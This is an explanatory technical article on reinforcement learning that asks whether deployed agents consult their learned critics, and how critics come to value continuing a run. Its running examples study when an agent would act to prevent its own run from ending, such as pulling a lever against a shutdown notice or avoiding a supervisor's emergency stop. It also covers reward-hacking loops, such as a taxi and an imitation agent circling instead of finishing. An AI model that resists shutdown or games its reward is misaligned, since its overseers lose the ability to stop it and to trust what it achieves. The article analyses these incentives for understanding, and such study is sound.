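# Whether deployed agents consult their learned critics: actor-critic, value-based and search-guided agents compared

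## Policies, critics and the parts of an agent that run after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores each step of its interaction with an environment. Many agents learn with both a policy and a critic. The policy, or actor, gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training may need both, but after deployment, when agents are in use and their weights no longer change, some act on the policy alone. Others still compute the critic's estimate before each action.

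The difference matters most when an agent encounters something new. Suppose a cleaning robot's training runs all stopped after 500 steps, whatever it did. Its critic may well assign a positive value to continuing. The robot then finds a switch that would end its run immediately, or one that would delay the ending. Whether the critic's estimate can affect what the robot does with the switch depends on which of its components are running and what input they receive.

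### States, rewards and values

A state, s, is the situation the agent is in, and an action, a, is one of the things it can do there. The policy, π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. After the action at time t comes a reward, rₜ. What the agent should maximise is the return, which adds up the rewards from now on and counts later ones for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

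The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that is seventeen steps away is worth 0.84. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets multiplying by γ at each step as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends at the next step. A discount of 0.95 then corresponds to an average run of about 20 steps, or two seconds if a step takes a tenth of a second. The agent's actions cannot change this assumed chance of ending. When a run actually enters a terminal state, no further reward counts, so the return from there is zero.

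Three quantities follow from the return. In each, E means the average over chance in the environment and over the policy's own choices.

- State value: V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]. This is the average return from state s when the policy makes every choice.
- Action value: Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]. This is the average return when the agent takes action a now and leaves all later choices to the policy.
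- Advantage: A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). This is how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in that state.

The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the advantages average to zero under the same weights. All three quantities are defined for a particular policy and change if the policy changes.

Murphy works through a small example, a vertical corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the lower exit pays 1, leaving by the upper exit pays nothing, and either one ends the run. With γ = 0.9 the best policy always moves down, and under that policy the values are these:

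| Square | V | Q(up) | Q(down) | Advantage of up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| Bottom | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | −0.19 |

Moving up from the top square is a termination-affecting option, meaning an action that changes whether or when the agent's run ends. It yields 0, while turning round yields 0.81. The 0.81 is the continuation value, which is the future reward expected if the run continues, compared with zero if it ends now.

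### Learning an estimate from a later estimate

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. The obvious way is to play a run to its end, add up the rewards, and move the estimate for each state some way towards the total. This is Monte Carlo estimation. Its totals vary a great deal from run to run, because each is the sum of many chance outcomes, and no learning can happen until the run is over. Temporal-difference learning updates after a single step instead:

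V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the correction. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, δ, which compares the old estimate with a target made of one real reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the usual name, bootstrapping, for revising one estimate using others without waiting for the full return.

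In the corridor, the reward spreads backwards through the estimates one square per run. Murphy starts every action value at zero, sets η to 1 and applies the same kind of update to Q. On the first run, the agent wanders until it leaves by the lower exit, and only the entry for moving down from the bottom square changes, from 0 to 1. On the second run, the agent steps from the middle square to the bottom one, where the estimate is now 1, so the entry for moving down from the middle becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third run, the entry for moving down from the top square becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the same way.

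Errors spread backwards by the same route, because each estimate's accuracy depends on the later estimates used to compute it. In bad cases, the estimates never converge. Murphy reproduces a classic counterexample with seven states in which every reward is zero. The correct value is therefore zero everywhere, and the estimator could represent it exactly. Yet temporal-difference updates on data from a different policy make its weights grow without bound. This divergence comes from combining bootstrapping, data from another policy, and an estimator whose weights are shared across states. Designers of working systems have remedies, but a critic's output is still an estimate shaped by its training rather than a measurement.

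A table like the one above has entries only for the states someone listed, whereas a neural network returns a number for any input of the right shape, including states that never occurred in training. This makes critics useful in large environments, but the number alone doesn't distinguish a meaningless estimate from a good one.

### Training signal or input to the choice

A critic can do two quite different jobs, and much confusion about what "the agent values" comes from running them together.

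One use of a critic is to train the policy. If δ is positive after the agent acts, the action went better than the critic predicted, so the training algorithm raises the probability that the policy gives to that action. If δ is negative, the algorithm lowers it. Here δ serves as a rough sample of the advantage. The critic influences the policy only through updates to the policy's weights, so this use ends when the weights stop changing. The policy needs only the state to produce its probabilities.

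The other job is to take part in the choice itself. With action values this is simple, because the agent can compute Q(s,a) for each available action and take the largest. State values are more awkward. V(s) rates the present situation and does not rank the actions open to the agent, and Murphy remarks that it is unclear how to get a policy from a value function alone. What is missing is a model, something that predicts what follows each action. With one, the agent can choose the action that maximises

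R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward and s′ is the state that the model predicts. Without one, a state-value critic could run at every step of deployment and still have no way to favour one action over another.

Here, an agent consults its critic if it computes the critic's output at decision time and lets that output change which action it takes. Running the critic is not enough, because designers often build the actor and the critic as two outputs of one network, and a deployed system of this kind may compute the value at each step without using it.

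### Planning during training and planning at the moment of action

Planning can similarly happen at two very different times. The McGill University course slides *Model-Based RL* use the word for any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy.

In background planning, the agent uses its model to generate imaginary experience and learns from it as it would from real experience. This improves a stored policy or value function for many states, long before the agent reaches most of them, and the agent can then act by quickly querying what it has stored. In decision-time planning, the agent starts from its current state, works out where various actions would lead, and picks one. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the output of decision-time planning as a single action for the current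 state; the value estimates computed along the way are usually discarded. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also distinguishes the two by when the model is used, and classes MuZero and PlaNet as decision-time planners. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines planning more narrowly, including only what happens at decision time.

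The simplest decision-time method is forward search. The agent starts from the current state and considers every action, then every state that could follow, then every action from there, down to a fixed depth d. It adds up the predicted rewards along each path and uses a learned V(s) to estimate the remaining reward where the search stops. It then takes the first action on the best path. The number of branches grows as (number of states × number of actions)ᵈ, so a problem with only three states and two actions has 6⁵ = 7,776 branches at depth five. Practical planners therefore search only some of them.

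According to Murphy, the extra computation lets the planner fit its choice to the present state without relying on a previously learned policy to generalise to it. Alver and Precup compared decision-time planning with background planning in theory and in small experiments. In the classical forms of both, which store values and models as tables, decision-time planning did worse than background planning. In the modern forms it did as well or better, both when the agent learned its model as it went and when the task changed. Part of their explanation is that a decision-time planner can still improve on its learned policy at test time.

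Whether an agent plans when it acts doesn't determine whether it consults a critic then, so both have to be checked. Some of the decision-time planners that Alver and Precup list simulate runs under a given policy and compare the total rewards. Others stop the runs early and use stored value estimates for the rest. An agent that did all its planning in the background may still query its stored value estimator every time it acts.

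### Three ways an option can be new

An option that affects the ending can also be new to the agent in more than one way, and what the trained components can do with it depends on how it is new.

An agent can reach a new place or object through familiar actions. For example, the cleaning robot drives forward, as it has done thousands of times, and finds a switch in front of it for the first time. Its list of actions has not changed. The state is unfamiliar, but the policy and the critic both accept it as input and return numbers. How reliable those numbers are depends on how well training on other states generalizes to this one.

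If someone adds a "shut down" command to the robot's list of actions, many networks will have no output for it, because they have one output for each action they were built with. A policy of this kind cannot give the command a probability, and an action-value critic of this kind cannot give it a value, until someone enlarges the network and trains it further. A critic that takes the action as part of its input can at least return a number. A state-value critic takes only states as input, but it can score the state that "shut down" leads to if a model supplies that state.

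A familiar action can start to have different consequences. For example, returning to the dock used to recharge the robot, but now it ends the run. This case is awkward because the action is the same and the state may look the same too. If a step up from the middle square of the corridor now ends the run with no reward, its true value drops from 0.73 to 0, but the stored estimate stays at 0.73 until further training corrects it. A model learned before the change will also predict the old result, but a simulator that contains the new rule will predict the new one.

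Murphy distinguishes generalising across states within one environment from generalising across environments whose rules differ in some hidden respect, as when a video game generates a new level for each run. The switch on the floor mainly requires the first kind, and the altered dock requires the second. The dock is harder still if the robot cannot observe any sign of the alteration. Neither kind covers an added command, because both assume a fixed list of actions.

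### Three questions for any agent

Whether a learned value for continuing can steer an agent, once an option that affects the ending appears, comes down to three questions:

1. Does the critic run at decision time, with an effect on the action?
2. Does the new option reach the critic as a separate candidate?
3. Is the critic's estimate accurate there?

If the agent doesn't use the critic to choose an action, the critic's estimates can affect the choice only through how they shaped the policy during training. The policy will not compute a fresh estimate of the new option's value.

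To compare options, an agent needs a separate estimate for each. If it can either trigger a switch that ends the run or drive past it, for example, a single value for the current state combines the outcomes of both choices. An option can also go unscored because the network has no output for it or because a search uses its limited branches on other options.

A critic's estimates can be inaccurate and still lead to the right action, as long as they rank the actions correctly. The corridor agent, for example, has an outdated estimate of 0.73 for stepping up from the middle square. It compares this with 0.90 for stepping down and moves down, which is still correct, so the error does no harm. If the change had instead made a step up lead straight to the exit that pays 1, the agent would still follow its critic's estimates, move down and miss the better option.

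The value of ending a run is especially hard to estimate accurately. The true value of a finished run is zero by definition, but a network will return a value near zero only if its training included similar endings. Otherwise the agent needs a model or a hand-written rule that marks the state as terminal. The robot's estimate of the value of continuing may also be inaccurate, because its critic learned from runs that all stopped at step 500, under a policy that had never had a switch to press.

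## How a critic comes to value continuing when the agent cannot affect the ending

A critic can learn the value of continuing even if the agent has never influenced when its runs end, because future reward depends on how long runs tend to last.

### Adding a chance of ending to the value equation

Suppose that each step ends the run with probability h, whatever the agent does. The agent collects the reward r for the step. With probability h the run is then over and the rest of the return is zero. With probability 1 − h the run goes on to the next state, s′, which is worth γV(s′) from where the agent stands now. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

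V(s) = E[r + h × 0 + (1 − h) × γV(s′)] = E[r + γ(1 − h)V(s′)]

Since γ and h appear only in the product γ(1 − h), a chance h of ending at each step acts like extra discounting. With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.05, the values are the same as with γ = 0.9405 and runs that never end.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that replacing the discount with a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, as in Murphy's interpretation, doesn't change the action values under any policy. The probability of surviving t steps is γᵗ, the same weight that discounting gives a reward t steps away.

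This equivalence holds only when the risk is constant. If the risk varies from run to run and the agent cannot observe it, no single discount factor fits. A run that has already lasted a long time is probably one of the safer ones, so average survival falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Fedus and colleagues tested this with an agent that chose among paths, where longer paths gave larger rewards but left more time for something to go wrong. Values computed with the correct survival curve had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor they tried. A constant h is a simplification that makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

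### Work, idling and a lever

Consider an agent that can either work, which pays 1, or idle, which pays 0. Every run ends with probability 0.1 per step, and γ = 1. The best policy is always to work, so V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10. The action values are

- Q(work) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- Q(idle) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Both action values include the same 9, the value of what comes after this step. The 9 cancels when the agent compares the two actions, so the agent chooses work, whose immediate reward is higher by 1. Any other number in place of the 9 would lead to the same policy. The critic learns the 9 anyway, because without it every prediction would be 9 too low.

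After training, the agent sees for the first time a notice that the run will end after this step unless it pulls a lever. Pulling the lever gives a reward of 0 and returns the risk of the run ending to the usual 0.1.

| Action | Reward now | Chance that the run continues | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the lever | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The old V already contains what is needed to prefer the lever. Pulling it leads back to an ordinary state, which the critic has seen many times and values correctly at 10. For any two actions that would lead to the same next state if the run continued, the comparison is

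Q(a) − Q(b) = r(a) − r(b) + γ[h(b) − h(a)]V(s′)

where h(a) is the chance that the run ends after action a. Throughout training h was the same for both actions, so the last term was zero. At the notice, h is 1 for working and 0.1 for pulling. The last term becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and pulling beats working by 8.

Whether a deployed agent makes this comparison depends on how it chooses its actions. The critic's output for the state with the notice may also be wrong. If the network's output doesn't change when the notice appears, it will still be 10 for working, which is now worth 1. The calculation also assumes that the notice appears only once. If notices kept appearing, the agent would spend some of its steps on the lever, and an ordinary state would be worth less than 10.

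In other settings, the agent's actions affect the ending during training. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied agents under an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who becomes more likely to stop the run as the agent's unwelcome actions add up. Their value equation has the same form as the one above, except that the chance of ending depends on what the agent has done so far. In one driving game, the passenger disliked it when the car collected coins. An agent that learned to estimate the risk of being stopped, and discounted future reward accordingly, scored 8.7, against 5.3 for a standard agent that ignored termination. It needed no explicit penalty for being stopped, because losing the later rewards was enough. In this setting, the last term of the comparison shapes the policy throughout training, whereas in the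 lever example the critic learns the number but it never shapes the policy.

### Termination and truncation

So far, an ended run has counted as worth zero from that point on. That depends on how the training code records the ending. A termination is an ending after which no reward counts, so the critic's target for the last step is just r. A truncation is a cut in the data after which the critic trains as if the run had gone on, with the target r + γV(s′). One flag usually separates the two cases:

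y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where d is 1 at a termination and 0 otherwise. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leaving out this flag is the most common mistake in computing returns, and it teaches the critic fake continuation values beyond the end of the run. The code may also have to fetch V(s′) separately at a truncation. As *rl-triton* (2026) points out, the next value stored in the data belongs to the following run.

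The choice makes a large difference to the worker's critic. Let γ be 0.9 and keep the 0.1 chance of ending:

- If the code records endings as terminations, V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 5.26.
- If it records them as truncations, V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10.

The agent's experience is the same in both cases. (With γ = 1, truncation would give V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution.)

Recording endings as truncations gives continuing a higher value, but it leaves the learner with no ending valued at zero for comparison. Suppose the engineers now include a few notices in training. If they record the resulting endings as truncations, and the state at the cut looks like any other, the target for working is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the target for pulling the lever is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent learns to keep working and let the run end. If they record terminations instead, working is worth 1 and pulling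 is worth 0.81 × 5.26 ≈ 4.26, so the agent learns to pull. The zero could also come from a planner's model. If that model marks the ending as terminal and the critic was trained on truncations, the preference for the lever is stronger, because pulling is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and working is worth 1.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, reaching the limit is a termination, and the agent needs the remaining time as part of its input. The code should treat the limit as a truncation if it is only a training convenience that gives the agent more varied starting points. The paper also recommends truncation for any other early ending that isn't part of the environment.

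"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares three agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1, and runs stop after three steps. An agent that knows the remaining time goes to the closest goal if it can get there, and otherwise stays put. An agent trained to treat the time limit as a truncation heads for the more valuable goal however far away it is. An agent trained to treat the limit as a termination, but not told the remaining time, always sets off for the closest goal, even when it can't reach it in time.

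To a critic without a clock, a fixed time limit looks like a random chance of ending. Suppose the cleaning robot, whose training runs all stopped after 500 steps, earns 1 per step without discounting, every step looks alike to its critic, and the code records the limit as a termination. The reward still to come falls from 500 at the first step to 1 at the last, and Monte Carlo estimation would settle on the average, 250.5. In one-step temporal-difference learning, one step in every 500 is an ending, so the estimate solves V = 1 + (499/500)V, which gives 500. That is too high everywhere except at the first step. Pardo and colleagues describe this kind of error as value leaking into states from which the reward is out of reach. A critic that receives the clock as an input learns a value that shrinks towards zero as the limit approaches.

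The apparent risk can also depend on the agent's behaviour even when the real risk does not. In an example from the same paper, an agent that stays in its starting state for all T steps of a run sees a 1/T chance of the run ending there. If it always leaves at once, it sees no chance of the run ending there. The time limit is the same in both cases, but leaving looks safer in the data.

Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, in both ways. With a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining some distance before it fell. With truncation, it trained on runs of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps.

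Older versions of Gym, a widely used library of training environments, reported both termination and truncation with a single "done" flag. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, Gym 0.26 and Gym's successor, Gymnasium, return separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft while a simulated supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. In one test they set the added reward to zero everywhere, which should have left the policy unchanged. But when they recorded the stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them, and its landing success rate collapsed. They explain that a run that has ended cannot collect more reward, and that this loss outweighed everything else in the objective. They therefore record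 stops as truncations instead. This supports the idea that a termination can act as a penalty without anyone assigning one, although here the agent's actions did affect whether a stop occurred.

### How the reward decides whether continuing is good or bad

In the lever example, continuing is attractive only because work earns a positive reward. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour in training, because working still earns 1 more than idling, but it does change the value of continuing. In the table below, γ is 1 again and pulling the lever earns the same reward as idling.

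| Reward for working | Reward for idling or pulling | V | Working at the notice | Pulling at the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −10 | −1 | −11 |

In the bottom row, each step of work gives a reward of −1, and the agent avoids an expected total reward of −9 by letting the run end. All three agents work at every step, so an observer could not tell them apart before the notice appeared, or infer from their learned behavior the sign of the value their critics put on continuing.

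*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises expected reward. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both results follow because death has a value of zero, as in the value equation, even if nothing in the agent represents that number.

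AIXI is a theoretical agent that learns about its environment from experience. As long as it survives, its estimated chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk, because it can never learn from its own death. A critic doesn't have this problem if the training code records terminations, since the code keeps running after the agent stops.

Negative rewards can make an ending attractive to an agent even if that ending exists only in how rewards are totaled. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) describes a simulated taxi that is penalized on almost every step while it collects a passenger and takes them to a destination. The designer can treat the pickup as the end of a subtask by setting the discount to zero there, so that later penalties do not count. If the zero applies to the act of picking up the passenger, the taxi completes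 the trip. If it applies whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the taxi drives one square away, comes back, and repeats this forever. Each return cuts off future penalties and incurs a penalty of 2.6, which is less than the penalty for delivering the passenger.

Many tasks instead give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, V is then the probability that the agent succeeds before the run ends. Suppose each step of work finishes the job with probability 0.3, and an unfinished run ends with probability 0.1. Then V = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × V, or about 0.81. If the notice appears, working gives a 0.3 chance of success and pulling the lever gives 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, so pulling is better. If each step finishes the job with probability 0.9, working gives 0.9 and pulling about 0.89, so working is slightly better. Once the job is done, continuing has no value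 because there is no more reward to earn.

With this kind of reward, robots often run out of time on a task they would have completed a little later. A critic that counts these runs as failures underestimates how good the policy is, which *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls truncation bias.

### Termination bias in imitation learning

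In these examples a designer chose the reward, but in adversarial imitation learning the reward is learned. A network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent receives more reward the more its actions resemble the expert's. The formula that converts the discriminator's output, D, into a reward can fix the reward's sign in advance. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined two common formulas, both used in methods that implicitly assigned zero reward after a run ended. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it acts as a bonus for every step survived. The reward log(D) is never positive, so it penalizes every step and makes an early ending attractive.

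They show how the first formula can go wrong, using the example of an expert that reaches a goal in two steps. The learned rewards are about 0.3 for the first step and 0.48 for the second, with almost no reward for a step backwards. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a total discounted reward of about 0.77. An agent that takes the first step, goes back, and then follows the expert's route collects the first reward twice and gets about 1.06. The agent therefore has an incentive to loop near the goal instead of finishing.

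Assigning zero value to the end of an episode can account for much of what an agent learns. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every action, so every step earned the same positive reward. Falling over ends a Hopper run, so the agent could earn more only by staying upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions. On two robot-arm tasks where finishing quickly mattered, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned much from the expert.

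*DERAIL* (2020) includes two diagnostic tests for this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the run. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one test and −1 in the other. A method with a built-in bias toward early endings does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1, and the reverse is true of a bias toward late endings.

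Researchers disagree about whether it is enough to let the reward take either sign. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that such rewards overcome both biases, on tasks with one or several ways of ending. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that with a reward of this kind, the agent often learns to end its runs quickly, because early in training the discriminator easily detects its clumsy actions and most rewards are negative. They add a "finished" state to the data and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, rather than fixing the value of an ending at zero. Ending a run then earns more if the expert's runs ended too.

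## Actor-critic agents: the critic trains the policy and is then left out

The worker's critic estimates the value of continuing at 9, which is high enough to make pulling the lever the right choice. But in an ordinary actor-critic agent, the policy alone picks the action, so this estimate can affect the choice only if it influenced the policy during training. Under the update rule, it has no such influence when no action affects the ending.

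### One update, from action to weights

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard example. It is a synchronous version of A3C, the algorithm that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built around many copies of the agent learning in parallel. In its simplest form, an update goes like this:

1. The policy gives each action a probability, and the agent samples one.
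2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
3. The critic computes V(s) and V(s′), and the training code forms δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), with zero in place of V(s′) if the run has terminated.
4. The code adds ηδ∇log π(a|s) to the policy's weights and moves the critic's V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

Here ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small weight change raises the sampled action's log-probability fastest, so a positive δ makes that action more likely. Practical versions often collect several rewards before relying on the critic's estimate, but they use the result in the same way.

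Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), reuses each batch of experience for several rounds of updates and limits how far they can move the policy. Once an action's probability has changed by more than, say, 20% in the direction its advantage estimate favours, that sample stops contributing. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit. As in A2C, the critic supplies the advantage estimates.

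Now take the worker, with γ = 1 and a critic that returns 10 for every ordinary state. The signal δ depends on what the agent did and on whether the run happened to end:

| Action | Run survives (probability 0.9) | Run ends (probability 0.1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 + 10 − 10 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | −1 |

Suppose the policy has a single weight, the log-odds of working, and currently works with probability 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, this probability rises to about 0.901 if the run continues after a step of work, and falls to about 0.892 if the run ends there. Nine increases offset one decrease, and the run continues after nine steps in ten, so the two effects cancel on average. Each ending counts against whatever the agent was doing at the time, and over many runs endings count against every action equally.

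### Which network runs after training

Once the weights are fixed, only the first of the four steps remains.

In some systems the critic can't run after training because it needs information that is only available during training. *EVOL* (2026) describes a program that recommends the order in which a student should study a set of topics. During training, the critic receives simulated changes in the student's mastery after each recommendation. A real tutoring system can't observe those changes before the student has practised, so the actor receives only the student's initial mastery. At deployment the actor produces the whole study path without the critic.

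Some agents described as actor-critic still consult their critics when deployed, so what follows about leaving out the critic does not apply to them. *DexWAC* (2026) describes a robot controller whose actor proposes 32 short action sequences at deployment and whose critic picks the one with the highest Q-value. *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) discards the actor and generates each action by following the critic's gradient.

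If the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic's training loss does not update the policy's weights, and the critic affects the policy only through the advantage estimates, as *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026) points out for a small actor-critic system in physics. If they share layers, learning to predict value also changes the features that the policy uses, and the deployed policy may retain some information about value.

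### Why the value of continuing cancels

Let c(s) be any quantity that is the same for every action in state s. Its average contribution to the policy's update is

E[c(s)∇log π(a|s)] = c(s) Σₐ π(a|s) × ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = c(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = c(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so no change of weights can raise all of them. Adding the same signal c for every action therefore doesn't change the policy's average update. Lehmann (2024) proves this for continuous actions too in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and notes that c may be random as long as it doesn't depend on the action.

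Textbooks use the result to justify subtracting V(s), which they call a baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the baseline as a way to compare an outcome with what one would have expected from that state. But the same algebra also removes the value of continuing. The mean signal for action a is

r(s,a) + γ(1 − h)E[V(s′)] − V(s)

For the worker, neither h nor the next state depends on the action, so the second term, like the third, is constant across actions and drops out of the average, leaving only r(s,a). If the probability of working is p, the expected change in the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p)[Q(work) − Q(idle)], which equals p(1 − p) because the difference in Q is 1. At p = 0.9 this is 0.09, whatever value the critic assigns to continuing.

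In most environments the action affects the next state, and the resulting differences in V(s′) do not cancel. A cleaning robot learns from these differences to drive towards the dirty part of the floor. But if h is constant, adding k to every reward raises every state value and every action value by the same amount, k/[1 − γ(1 − h)], so every advantage stays the same. The three workers whose critics valued an ordinary state at 10, 0 and −10 therefore receive the same expected policy updates throughout.

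So the policy never learns a preference about endings from the update. When the notice first appears, the deployed policy produces action probabilities by generalising from states without notices, and in nearly all of those it learned to work. It will probably keep working, receive 1 and miss out on an expected 9. It might pull the lever if pulling levers had been rewarded elsewhere in training, but not because it compared 9 with 1.

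### What the leftover noise can do

The value of continuing affects the spread of the updates but not their average. In the table above, the signal for each action has a standard deviation of 3, three times the difference of 1 that the policy must learn from. If work earned a reward of 100 and idling earned 99, an ordinary state would be worth 1,000, and the standard deviation would be 300 while the difference stayed at 1. The agent would then need 10,000 times as many samples to detect the difference equally well.

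*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a baseline can determine which policy the agent ends up with, even though it doesn't change the expected gradient. In one experiment, the agent chose repeatedly between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. It learned by natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to the current policy, with a fixed baseline of −1. Because even a reward of 0 exceeded this baseline, each time the agent chose the worse action, it became more likely to choose it again. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs got stuck on that action. A high baseline instead keeps the agent trying alternatives.

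Reducing variance does not guarantee the best policy either. Chung and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the baseline with the least variance can lead to the wrong action, while another with more variance always leads to the right one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, with the true state value as the baseline and suitable step sizes, natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1. That baseline makes the updates less aggressive, but the variance is unbounded with or without it.

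A critic whose estimates are at the wrong level can therefore affect what the actor learns. If the worker's critic still returned 0 everywhere, as it might early in training, the mean signals would be 1 for working and 0 for idling, and the policy could commit too early to whatever it had sampled. This would affect the choice between working and idling, but it would not link any action to preventing an ending, because no action in training prevented one.

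### Policy outputs keep differences and lose the level

Many algorithms also reward a policy for staying random. At each step they add β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. The best policy then has an exact form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/β)

Taking logarithms gives β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) = β log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/β) is the state value, including the entropy bonus.

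At β = 1, action values of 10 and 9 give the worker a 73% chance of working. If continuing were worth 900, the values would be 901 and 900, and the chance would still be 73%. These values exclude the bonus. With the bonus included, continuing is worth about 11.8 to this worker, and the chance of working is unchanged. The outputs determine the difference between any two action values in a state, but not their common level.

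*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) states the general result that, with an entropy bonus, policy gradient methods find the optimal Q-function only up to an additive constant. The paper compares these methods with soft Q-learning, which learns action values under the same bonus, and splits the gradient of the soft Q-learning loss into two parts. One part is the policy gradient. The other fits a state value to the observed returns, which determines the constant. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) also finds that policy gradients leave the constant undetermined, and *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) gives a quicker proof that both methods reach the same optimum. Two agents can thus behave identically in training although one stores the value of continuing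 in its outputs and the other does not.

A language model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, can be read as a critic that every model carries into deployment, but their level is arbitrary unless something else in training fixes it. In *From r to Q∗*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, and show that the logits are always the optimal action values for some reward function. They also point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the policy unchanged but gives different action values and a different reward.

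Their derivation does add a qualification. Training of this kind usually penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is typically the model as it was beforehand. In that case

β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Anyone who knew the rewards could use the probabilities to work out how much the value changes from one state to the next. For the worker, a similar calculation recovers the value itself. The logarithm of 0.73 is −0.31, and solving −0.31 = 1 + 0.9V − V gives V ≈ 13.1, which is the correct value with the entropy bonus. This calculation requires knowing the reward and the risk of ending, which the policy does not output.

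Later work makes it harder to treat logits as a ready-made critic. According to *Q-SFT* (2024), learning values is so different from predicting the next token that it normally requires new output heads with freshly initialised weights. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) criticises, as its title indicates, the quality of rewards inferred from a model's probabilities. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses Q-learning to train the logits themselves towards action values. Their level could then be meaningful, though sampling from the resulting probabilities would still discard it.

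### Actors that learn from the critic's slope

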